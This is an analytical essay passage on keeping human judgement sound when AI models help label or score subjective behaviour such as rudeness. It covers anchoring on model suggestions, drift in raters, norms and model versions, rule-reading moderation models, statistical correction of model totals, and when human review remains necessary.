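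The F1 scores fit both explanations. Suppose the suggestions led both groups of raters to the same correct labels, and each model matched those labels at 0.79. If the models made independent mistakes, they would match each other at roughly 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.62, which is the reported figure. But the two groups might equally have moved towards different answers, each following its own model. Comparing the two groups' labels directly would help show which happened. The results from the highlighted form are some evidence for anchoring, because it gave raters the same information as the written list but produced more unanimous agreement with GPT-4.

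### Why anchoring is hard to detect

When a task has right answers, researchers can plant wrong suggestions and count how many people accept them. Judgements of rudeness often have no single right answer, and the model's suggestion is usually plausible. A rater who switches from "not rude" to "rude" has moved between two defensible answers, and may sincerely believe the second was their own.

Checking quality by measuring agreement between raters makes matters worse, because anchoring raises agreement. Suppose listeners are evenly split on whether each clip in a set contains an interruption, and a model labels half the clips "interruption". Each rater accepts the model's suggestion 40% of the time and otherwise judges independently, so each gives the suggested label on 70% of clips. Two raters now agree on 58% of clips instead of 50%, and alpha rises from zero to 0.16. Majority voting amplifies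 the model's influence, since a majority of five raters matches the model on 84% of clips, compared with 70% for a single rater and 50% without anchoring.

These labels would also invalidate a test of whether the model can replace a human rater. The model agrees with each rater 70% of the time, while the raters agree with one another 58% of the time, so the model would look like a better rater than another person.

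### Experts and editable suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers as raters and models from 2023 and 2024. They say that experts, or people with ties to the community being studied, might resist the models' suggestions more. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with such people and a current model, but two later studies cover parts of the question.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates in view. A common measure of influence, the weight of advice, is

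weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

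The experts' estimates improved overall, although some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone worked alone first. In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Expertise therefore seems to reduce anchoring but not eliminate it, at least on a task with a right answer.

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, studied a more ambiguous task and found a milder effect. Eighteen volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled each one, including whether it was normal or abnormal. When they edited a model's suggestions, they worked 23% faster and agreed with each other somewhat more, mainly about when events started and ended. The variety of event labels hardly changed. The variety of normal and abnormal labels, measured by entropy,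 fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60.

The volunteers submitted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and reversed the model's normal or abnormal label 32% of the time. This is good evidence that people do not simply approve whatever they see. It is weaker evidence that the suggestions did not influence their judgements, because entropy measures how mixed the labels are, not which label is more common. If suggestions moved a group from 30% "abnormal" to 70%, its entropy would stay the same. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that their study is too small to rule out subtler anchoring. To detect it, a team would need to check how often unassisted raters chose the model's label, as Schroeder and colleagues did.

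### When people and AI do better together

Giving advice half the weight can be sensible. If an expert's estimates of tumour cells and the AI's are both typically off by 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent, averaging the two cuts the typical error to about 7 points. If the AI is typically off by only 4 points, the average is off by about 5.4, which is better than the expert alone but worse than the AI alone. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts did better with AI than alone, which is compatible with either case.

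*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) says that having people review AI-suggested labels can cost less than labelling by hand and be more accurate than using the AI alone. This is a strong argument for showing raters suggestions when they are looking for a fact, such as a number in a company's accounts.

The argument that combining human and model answers improves accuracy applies much less to a perceiver-dependent measure. If a company wants to know whether a remark offended a colleague, the colleague's reaction is the data. Averaging it with a model's prediction produces a number that describes neither the reaction nor the prediction. The company may still want the model to help estimate how a wider group would react, but it can collect the human and model answers separately and combine them afterwards with a formula. This keeps whatever accuracy the combination offers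 and leaves the human answers available for checking the model.

### Keeping human answers independent

The most direct remedy is for raters to judge first and see the model's answer afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* and *SciPaths* (2026) both used this order. In *SciPaths*, experts broke scientific papers down into the earlier advances they depended on. Those with AI help drafted their own answers before consulting a model, and pairs of raters agreed about as much with that help as without it. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the remedy, because the assisted experts used different models and so had no shared suggestions to converge on.

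In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants saw a number either before or after reading background information, then estimated the true value. On average, their estimates covered 51% of the distance from the number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came later. Delaying a suggestion therefore helps, though participants did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the number, as a rater who judges first would have to.

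A team should save both the rater's first answer and any revision. It can then ask whether the rater had missed something in the clip or simply found the model's reading persuasive. An oversight justifies correcting the label, but persuasion does not if the score is supposed to represent the rater's own reaction.

Reviewers who judge before seeing a model's suggestions give up most of the time savings the suggestions might offer, though Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions saved no time. Volunteers in Gutiérrez and colleagues' study said the suggestions mainly helped them decide how to divide up a video. The company with the meeting software could therefore have a model mark where two voices overlap but leave the rudeness label blank.

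Schroeder and colleagues propose another remedy, which they did not test: showing raters several readings, or the model's confidence, instead of one answer. This could show raters an interpretation they had not considered, but they might still favour whichever reading came first or had the best explanation.

Keeping an unassisted group has better support, since we know that the count of data-based decisions rose from 4 to 19 only because Schroeder and colleagues had a control group. The unassisted group can be a random share of the ordinary work and can double as an audit sample. It must be fairly large for a team to detect small effects. If suggestions raise raters' rate of agreement with the model from 50% to 60%, a team needs nearly 400 clips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

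The jump from 0.47 to 0.79 is also the best reason never to score a model on labels it suggested. Using a different model for the suggestions doesn't fully solve the problem. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's at 0.62 but unassisted raters' at only 0.44, so a test set built with GPT-4's suggestions would probably inflate Llama's score too. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used a safer method to check a model's labels for emotional support: two clinically trained raters coded 60 responses without seeing the model's labels.

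Reviewers of live cases often have to see the model's decision, and the design of the review form can affect their judgement. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Participants accepted more errors when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. A moderation form that asks for written reasons only when a reviewer overrules the model could have the same effect, so agreeing and disagreeing should take similar effort.

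Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a company might want to recruit sceptics. That could work for emissions figures. But if sceptics differ from other people in what they find rude, using them to review rudeness scores would also change whose standard the scores represent.

### When the person being measured sees the score

A person can also review a model's judgement of their own behaviour. Several research teams have built software that shows doctors how they come across to patients, partly because implicit racial bias can affect how doctors speak to patients. *ConverSense* describes an early system that rated dominance, warmth, engagement and interactiveness from 1 to 6, with 3 as neutral, following a scheme that trained observers use to code medical visits. The software based its ratings on features of speech such as talk time and turn-taking, and did not analyse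 the words.

Five physicians each saw two actors playing patients and then looked at a model's scores of how they had communicated. All five liked the idea of getting such data, but the numbers puzzled them. "My overall affect is 2.86, is that good or bad?" one asked. Another said each person has their own definition of the signals. A physician who thought a score of 2.8 was too low pointed to the concessions she had made to the patient, which the model could not have recognised because it did not analyse words. On average, the physicians rated their trust in the model at 5.2 out of 10.

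Their caution was reasonable. In *Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient-provider communication*, Bedmutha, Bascom and colleagues (2024) trained related models on 145 recorded visits and tested them on 108 new ones. The models had to distinguish average from high levels of each signal. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, they scored 58% for the clinician's dominance and 45% for the clinician's warmth. All seven models passed a fairness test comparing white patients with others, but the test only required similar rates of high scores for both groups, so a model that guessed at random would also pass.

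Bedmutha and colleagues also showed mock-ups of feedback tools to 24 clinicians. Fifteen found raw counts of behaviour, such as interruptions, insufficient without the context of the conversation. One clinician, who had 15 minutes per visit and sometimes had to interrupt to get the information, said, "Not all interruptions are bad." The researchers concluded that broader signals such as warmth might be more useful than counts. But the physicians in *ConverSense*, who had received scores for those broader signals, also wanted to know about interruptions, pauses and talk time.

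Clinicians in both projects suggested adding clips from the visit, which could reconcile these requests. A count shows what happened but not whether it mattered, and a warmth score is a judgement without the evidence for it. With a clip, a doctor who cut off a long story to ask about chest pain could recognise the moment and explain why they did it.

The doctor's explanation should not automatically settle the matter, since people have reasons to excuse themselves. One physician in *ConverSense* said of the patients, "they weren't very warm so I wasn't too warm to them". Patterns across many visits are harder to explain away. In *Designing Communication Feedback Systems To Reduce Healthcare Providers’ Implicit Biases*, a more detailed report on the sessions with the 24 clinicians, 14 wanted to compare their behaviour across patient groups. One thought the comparison might show that they interrupted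 one group more than another. A good reason for one interruption would not explain such a gap, although differences in the patients' medical problems might.

Doctors may also anchor on the scores the software gives them. They could avoid this, as other raters can, by rating the visit before seeing the software's rating. Trained coders supplied the labels for these models, so the scores don't reflect patients' own views. A clinic would need to ask patients whether they felt their doctor was warm.

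Most of the 24 clinicians did not want feedback during a visit. One found it ironic that doctors might have to look away from the patient to read a watch's reminder to look at the patient more. Participants also feared that supervisors or insurers would use the scores punitively, and *ConverSense* warns against using such data to evaluate physicians' performance. The models are so close to guessing that such evaluations would be hard to justify even if everyone agreed on what warmth meant.

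### Later work on clinicians' communication

Small datasets had long held this field back. *A scoping review of AI, speech and natural language processing methods* (Albert, McKinstry and Luz, 2024) covered research up to January 2021 and found that most studies used little data, often from actors playing patients. In *CommSense*, Wang, Hassan and colleagues (2024) also relied on simulated visits, using smartwatches to record 40 clinicians and students in palliative care scenarios. They classified qualities such as empathy and clarity as good or bad, with an average balanced accuracy of about 78%.

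Other researchers began to analyse the words. *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals* (2024) used transcripts of 782 primary care visits and reported an average accuracy of 90.1%. Always guessing the most common rating would have been right about 85% of the time in Bedmutha and colleagues' data, so 90.1% is only a small improvement on that baseline if the ratings in the 2024 paper were as lopsided.

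Some clinicians in the earlier studies had suggested using feedback in medical training, and newer software does this. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (Hasan, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPHIE 2.0, a platform where clinicians and students practise with AI patients in 24 scenarios and a language model scores their communication. Of 59 participants, 83% found it clinically relevant. That doesn't show they communicated better afterwards, but an earlier randomised trial found that practice with the first version improved communication about serious illness. Training also avoids part of the context problem, because the designers write each patient's situation and a bad score doesn't harm anyone's care.

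There is much less evidence from ordinary visits, even though clinics now use AI to write notes from recorded consultations. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of these documentation tools, found that none of the implementation studies it included had measured communication quality with a validated instrument. Researchers therefore can't yet say whether recording makes doctors warmer, by letting them pay more attention to the patient, or makes both doctors and patients more guarded.

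## Keeping human guidance current

A company can write a clear guideline, recruit suitable raters and test its model carefully, and still be measuring the wrong thing two years later. Words and norms shift, so people may start to hear a harmless remark as an insult, and an old insult can come to be used as a joke. The people served change, for example when a call centre takes on customers in a second country. Raters' standards move as they work, and developers replace the model with a newer one. Researchers call all of these changes drift. Any of them can raise or lower the same score, but each needs a different response.

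### Words, norms and the mix of cases

The word "gammon" once meant only ham, but is now also a political insult. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 language models handle such changes, using Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that people had labelled as hateful or not. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. The researchers argue that models rely on older associations and miss newer ones.

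Their own figures suggest that most of GPT-4o's fall came instead from hateful posts being rarer in the 2022 sample. One weak model apparently never labelled anything hateful, so the share of hateful posts can be calculated from its score on the remaining posts. That share was about half in the 2017 sample but only 29% in the 2022 sample. When hateful posts are rarer, a model with the same rate of false alarms makes more of them for every hateful post it finds, which lowers F1. The scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarms rose from about 31% of the other posts to 36%. Without that rise, F1 would still have dropped to about 0.63. A team that saw only the falling score might teach its model new slang when the main change was in how many posts were hateful.

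A second experiment by the same team avoids this problem. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling", and GPT-4o changed its label for 9% of the sentences. Newer models' training data will include these words, but new ones will keep appearing. *HALTT* (2026), a project on hateful vocabulary over more than a century, also cites studies in which classifiers did much worse on posts written long after their training data.

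Old test sets can hide such weaknesses. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked the models on four fixed benchmarks, and each ranking correlated slightly negatively with the ranking based on dated posts (−0.15 to −0.28). With so few models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, but a high rank on a fixed benchmark did not reliably predict a high rank on the dated posts.

When the population changes, the existing raters may no longer be the right people to ask, even if their ratings are consistent. A company that opens an office in Mumbai needs raters there too, and they should judge the old clips as well as their own colleagues' meetings.

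### Why a rare category can widen

Raters can change their standards without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call in-between shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose mix stayed the same kept to their original standard.

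The effect was hard to prevent. It persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, when they asked students to be consistent, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed their category of blue. In two other experiments, participants who saw fewer threatening faces began to see neutral ones as threatening, and participants who saw fewer unethical research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Most of these experiments involved only a few dozen people, but the effect appeared in all seven.

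One explanation, described in Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, is that people judge an item partly by how it ranks among those they have seen recently. If so, filtering out some items could change how people judge the rest. Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts a day, of which 500 are clear insults, 100 are borderline and 400 are harmless. The platform then installs a model that removes the clear insults before anyone sees them. The borderline posts, which used to rank in the middle, are now the worst that the moderators read. Moderators may start calling them insults, although neither the posts nor the guideline has changed. If the platform trains its next filter on those decisions, the filter will remove borderline posts as well, and moderators will be left comparing milder ones.

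That loop is extrapolated from laboratory studies that used no filter, and other research suggests the opposite effect. People searching for rare things, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that when only 10% of items were positive, raters missed an average of 51% of the positives.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants widened their category of blue, perhaps because they noticed themselves saying "blue" less often and tried to compensate. When told after each dot whether they were right, participants narrowed the category, probably because most of their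 mistakes were now false alarms.

Moderators hear more about wrongful removals, which users can appeal, than about insults they wrongly left up, which may never come up again. That could make moderators more lenient even as the filter pushes them to be stricter, so a platform has to measure the shift. Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing in cases with known answers and giving immediate feedback on those, though they note that nobody knew how well such occasional feedback would work. Rudeness has no known answers, but a team can use cases it has already settled under its guideline. This suits raters who apply a rule, but it would be a mistake with raters who report their own reactions, because the feedback would train those reactions out of them.

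### Shifts during labelling projects

Annotators' standards also shift in ordinary labelling work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native Setswana speakers label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement coefficient fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, a decline that the overall figure of 0.76 doesn't show. Two raters also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop thinking about each item.

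The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the raters labelled a tweet. The agreement coefficient was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that university deadlines stretched out the later batches. The 0.98 looks suspiciously high, because three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet within a minute, yet this happened 901 times. They may have been sitting together and comparing notes. Measuring agreement would also not have revealed any drift that all three raters shared.

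Another project, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), hid repeated items among new ones to check each rater's consistency. Two people marked whether they found a stock turn of phrase in research papers annoying. One gave the same label to 61 of 80 repeats and the other to 67, and the few changes to or from "annoying" showed no significant trend. Yet one rater's share of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Because the label is so rare, 80 repeats contain too few "annoying" cases to detect a near doubling.

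Even this check is impossible with many datasets. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* had to simulate experts to study how their accuracy changes on hate speech, because the dataset of 24,783 tweets had no record of any rater's accuracy over time. Saving a rater ID and a timestamp with every label takes almost no extra work.

### Criteria that form during grading

People sometimes change their standards deliberately. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people use a tool for checking a language model's output, which consisted of lists of names and other entities taken from tweets. Participants graded outputs as good or bad and chose criteria for automatic checks. The researchers found that grading changed the participants' criteria, an effect they call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output,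 and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided that a list could pass if most of its entries were proper nouns.

People therefore have to start grading to find out what their criteria are, even though grading requires criteria. Later studies of similar tools found much the same. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), someone scoring patients' cases added age to the criteria after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) discovered logical flaws in their own scoring rules by applying them to real writing.

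Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting the criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model will produce different ones. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people are partly just reacting to the particular outputs they see. For example, participants may have relaxed the proper-noun rule because they understood the task better, or because they had got used to mediocre lists.

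A team can test a new criterion by applying it to the first cases. If it also gives better answers there, as judged by someone who has not just read many bad outputs, the team has probably learned something. It then has to regrade those cases, because their labels follow the old criterion. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier ones, which fits the automatic checks to a standard the grader no longer holds.

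### When developers replace the model

A model update can change scores more abruptly than any drift in people's judgments. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude Opus versions and by 53 between the Gemini versions, and no paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Rerunning a single version changed at most five verdicts, so chance cannot explain the fall.

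*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a different failure after a small update from Mistral. The new version gave 93% of research proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. A company that checked only whether its software still returned scores would have missed the problem.

Model updates can make grading stricter or more lenient, so users cannot correct for them by assuming that each new version will be stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring. All five changed how severely the models graded, but in no consistent direction, even within one company's models. Agreement with human scores rose with one Claude Sonnet update and fell with the next.

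These studies concern papers, proposals and essays, but a rudeness score that depends on a threshold can have the same problem. The company should use a fixed model version, record it with every score, and run the old and new versions on the same clips before switching. It should do the same for prompts. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell whether the judge has changed or the material it judges has. It simulates a silent update by instructing the same model to pick the lower score whenever two scores seem to fit.

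### Separating a change in raters from a change in data

Suppose raters call 10% of a random sample of meeting clips rude in January and 16% of a new sample in July. Either the meetings have become ruder or the raters have become stricter. To find out which, the company has the raters judge the January clips again in July.

| | Rated in January | Rated in July |
|---|---|---|
| January clips | 10% rude | 14% rude |
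| July clips | | 16% rude |

The January clips have not changed, so four points of the six-point increase, from 10% to 14%, come from the raters. Only the remaining two points, from 14% to 16%, can come from the meetings, because the raters applied the same standard to both sets.

If each sample has 400 clips, and in July the raters change 6% of the January labels to "rude" and 2% the other way, the four-point change is uncertain by about plus or minus 2.7 points. The two-point difference compares different clips, so it is uncertain by about five points, and the meetings may not have changed at all.

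The old clips should be a random sample. To keep raters from recognising them, a team should mix them with new clips and leave several months between ratings. If some raters have left, the team should compare the remaining raters' new ratings with their earlier ones and look separately at how the newcomers differ.

Re-rating shows that the raters' standard has moved but not whether the move is justified. Colleagues in general may have become less tolerant of the behaviour in the clips, or the raters may have become stricter because a filter removed everything worse from their queue for six months. A few people from the same community who have never worked on the queue can help settle this by labelling the January clips. If their labels match the raters' from January, the raters have probably drifted. If they match the raters' from July, the norm has probably changed.

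### An update cycle

These checks fit into a routine that a team can repeat every few months, and whenever the model changes:

1. Keep a guideline with a version number, a date and example cases on both sides of every difficult line.
2. Have raters judge a fixed set of old items again, hidden among new ones.
3. Have people judge a fresh random audit sample without seeing the model's answers, which could anchor them.
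4. Sort the disagreements into errors, gaps in the rule and changes of norm.
5. Have named people revise the guideline and record what they changed and why.
6. Retest the raters and the model under the new version, with a new replacement test if the model stands in for people.

*LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations* (Pujari and Goldwasser, 2024) offers a useful format for the first step. A language model described the social norms in about 23,000 Chinese conversations, and people who knew the culture grouped the descriptions into concepts such as "respect for authority". Each entry states where the norm applies, who has to follow it, who is affected and what a violation looks like. Software then assigned more descriptions to each concept, and the same people marked five to ten good and bad examples to correct it before the next round. The final 35 concepts covered 64%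 of the descriptions. A guideline for rudeness would probably have similar gaps, so raters need a way to report a case that no rule fits.

Sorting the disagreements takes the most judgement. For example, a guideline might count it as rude to post jokes in a meeting's chat while a colleague is presenting. If a rater marks a joke in one clip, then withdraws the label on learning that it was posted before the presentation began, the rater made an error and the guideline can stay as it is. If another clip shows someone talking over an automated voice, which the guideline doesn't mention, the guideline has a gap and someone has to write a rule. In a third clip, the guideline clearly applies, but most people in the company, including presenters, now enjoy the jokes. The norm has changed, so training raters to apply the old rule more carefully would make the score less accurate.

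The names in the fifth step matter because changing a norm means deciding whose view counts, and people affected by the score should know whom to ask about it. The record should also separate edits that alter decisions from edits that don't, because only edits that alter decisions call for a full retest. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) collected the rules of Reddit communities every week or two. Most changes were to things like punctuation and capital letters, but a few added new rules that would change what moderators removed.

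### Models that read the rules

Revising a guideline used to require labelling new data and training a new classifier. Some moderation models, such as CoPE, now read the written policy each time they judge a post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models that anyone can download. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a much smaller one. It can answer immediately, or it can first give its reasons and list the categories violated so that an auditor can check them.

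A policy team that uses foundation models can change a sentence of its policy and apply it the same day, but predicting the effect of the change is harder. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models different amounts of the social network Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions on 4,000 posts with labels the researchers had assigned. Models given only brief definitions flagged far too many posts. Detailed rules roughly halved the number flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on a random sample of 1,000 posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system, although only about 27 posts in that sample broke the rules.

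Much of what the policy team writes may also have no effect on the models' decisions. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for the rules behind each decision on one set of posts, Gemma 4 left half of the 177 rules uncited. Some of those rules may not have applied to the posts, but the team that wrote them would want to know that they went uncited. When two models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules, which could help a team find rules that conflict.

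OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

A platform can also express its policy through past decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a system that does this at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, for posts that set men and women against each other. For each post, the system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 labelled ones and sets the risk level by a vote among those that are similar enough. If none is similar enough, a person decides. People can change the policy by relabelling cases in the library, without retraining the model.

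The team tested this on a real moderation problem, in which a revision changed the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts but not their content. The table shows the average share of posts at each of four risk levels that a method identified correctly.

| Method | Old policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model reading the written policy | 50% | 46% |
| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 77% | 66% |
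| Voting by similar past cases | 84% | 83% |

The written policy held up fairly well after the revision but was never very accurate on so subtle a category. The fine-tuned model did much worse, probably because the team did not retrain it on the revised labels, which would have been a fairer comparison. Case voting held up, but somebody had to supply new labels for about 8,000 cases, if the library changed as much as the rest of the data. A small company might find it more realistic to rewrite a paragraph. Majumdar and colleagues found that examples and written rules worked about equally well on Bluesky, but examples cost about three times as much with commercial models.

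Reddit communities write their own rules, and *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tests whether models can apply them and identify which one a comment breaks. Because the people who write the rules know the local norms, a forum for blunt debate need not have the same standards of politeness as a support group. But testing takes more work, since every community needs its own labelled cases and small ones may have too few. A model that reads the rules at run time will also apply a careless edit immediately. The volunteers who write the rules may not represent quieter members.

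### Correcting the overall rate

Between revisions, a team can use its audit sample to correct the model's totals, just as it can when a model has failed a replacement test. Suppose a model marks 12% of 100,000 calls as negative. In a random audit of 400, people mark 18% as negative and the model marks 13%, so the team adds the difference:

corrected rate = 12% + (18% − 13%) = 17%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it works even if the model is badly biased. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's average on the audited calls and its average on all calls estimate the same quantity, so its bias cancels out and the result reflects the human reviewers' standard. This holds only if the audit is a random sample of the same calls, so last year's audit cannot correct this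 year's total.

The uncertainty depends on how often people and the model differ. Say that people alone mark 7% of the audited calls as negative and the model alone marks 2%. Count the first kind as +1, the second as −1 and every other call as 0. The average is 0.05, the five-point correction. The variance is 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05², or 0.0875, and the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.0875 / 400) = 0.029

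The corrected rate is therefore 17%, plus or minus about 2.9 points. The 100,000 model labels add almost nothing to this uncertainty. The 400 human labels alone would give 18%, plus or minus 3.8 points, and the team would need about 675 human labels to reduce that margin to 2.9 points.

A more accurate model reduces the number of human labels needed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that adjusts how much weight the model gets. With this version, the number of labels needed falls by roughly the squared correlation between the model's answers and people's, according to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). In this example, the reduction is about 45%. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), using the model's probabilities can give more precise results than using its yes-or-no answers.

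*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that analyses using uncorrected model labels reported effects that did not exist 30% to 38% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. One correction method brought the rate back to 5% with only 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, analysing those alone gave the best balance between false findings and missed ones, so a team that can carry out a large audit may not need the model's labels for this purpose.

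Prediction-powered correction adjusts the measured rate to match the standard of the people in the audit, even when that standard changes. If they have become stricter since January, the corrected rate will rise even if callers are no more negative than before, so the team still has to re-rate old items to interpret a trend.

### The cost of revising often

Every revision makes it harder to compare scores over time. At Xiaohongshu, one policy change gave a fifth of the posts a different label, so a chart of risky posts spanning that date would show a jump or a fall that users hadn't caused. A revision may also affect some topics more than others. In October 2022, Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X add context to posts, changed how it scored its raters. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), the share of notes that earned "helpful" status then rose from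 6% to 13% on controversial topics and from 6% to 20% on others. The scoring change may not have caused the whole increase, but anyone comparing topics across that date could mistake its effect for a change in the notes themselves.

When a guideline changes, a team can keep scores comparable by scoring one set of items under both versions. If the old guideline marks 20% of 500 clips as rude and the new one marks 26%, six points of any increase on the chart come from the new guideline. This corrects the average, but it doesn't help an employee whose remarks are marked rude only under the new version.

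Frequent revision is also unfair to the people scored. Two support agents who talk to customers in the same way could get different appraisals because one had most of their calls in March and the other in May, after the guideline changed. This is a good argument for keeping the rules fixed during an appraisal period, announcing changes in advance and never applying them to earlier conduct, since no one could have followed a rule that didn't exist yet.

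Keeping a guideline unchanged also harms people if the guideline is wrong. Suppose an audit finds that a guideline treats friendly overlap in conversation as rude and so penalises everyone with a high-involvement style. If the company kept it until December to keep a chart consistent, it would knowingly give those employees bad scores. The company should suspend that part of the score at once and reopen the appraisals that relied on it. For private reminders, where changing a rule affects people little, it can revise the guideline as soon as it finds a fault.

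## Uses that require a person whatever the model's accuracy

The reason to keep a guideline fixed until an appraisal period ends is fairness, which would still apply if the model were more accurate. There is a similar argument that a person has to be involved when a score affects someone's job, medical care or ability to speak in public, even if the model agrees with human raters as well as they agree with one another.

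One reason to require a person is that the person being scored may know something the recording leaves out. Suppose a support agent talks over a caller because the agent's screen shows that the caller is about to pay the same bill twice. Raters who hear only the audio will score the interruption as rude, and so will a model that matches them. A replacement test can't expose this mistake because the raters and the model both lack the information on the screen, which the agent could supply in a minute.

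Taken alone, this supports a right to be heard more than a right to a human judge. A language model could ask the agent what happened and revise the score, perhaps more patiently than a supervisor with forty appeals to read. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, goes further. He thinks individual justice, the idea that each case deserves a judgement on its own merits, needs human judgement because a model applies patterns from other people's cases. The law professor Aziz Huq is sceptical of a right to a human decision, since people have biases and blind spots too, and would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

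Huq's alternative suits predictions that later events can check, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, but no later event will show whether a remark was rude. The company therefore has to choose whose judgement the model should match, and as with the two offices, that choice can decide the verdict. An agent who loses a bonus because of it can reasonably ask who made the choice and why. Someone at the company has to be able to answer, and to change the standard if the reasons are poor.

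This last reason still applies however accurate the model becomes. It requires a named person to be responsible for the standard and someone to hear appeals, but it doesn't require a reviewer on every call. Software could score a million calls unaided for private feedback, as long as someone remained answerable for how it defined rudeness.

### When human review excuses a bad system

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues against relying on human overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 oversight policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

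A made-up example shows how the two flaws combine. Software flags 1,000 remarks as rude, and 200 of the flags are wrong by the standard of the people affected. Reviewers overturn 30% of the wrong flags, which corrects 60 errors, but they also overturn 5% of the 800 right ones, which adds 40. Errors fall only from 200 to 180, yet the company can now tell every employee that a person checked the result.

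The reviewers in this example may be conscientious. But Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). They may also anchor on the software's answer.

Courts can also give human discretion too much credit. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they kept discretion over the sentence. That discretion is a good safeguard only if judges can tell when the score is wrong.

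One reply to Green is that much of the research on overseers concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the overseer's job is to catch wrong answers. Someone who hears an agent's appeal has to learn what the recording left out and take responsibility for the standard. A person can do that reasonably well even if they are bad at spotting errors in a queue. Another reply is that employers can design better reviews by giving each reviewer fewer cases and having them make a first judgement before they see the score.

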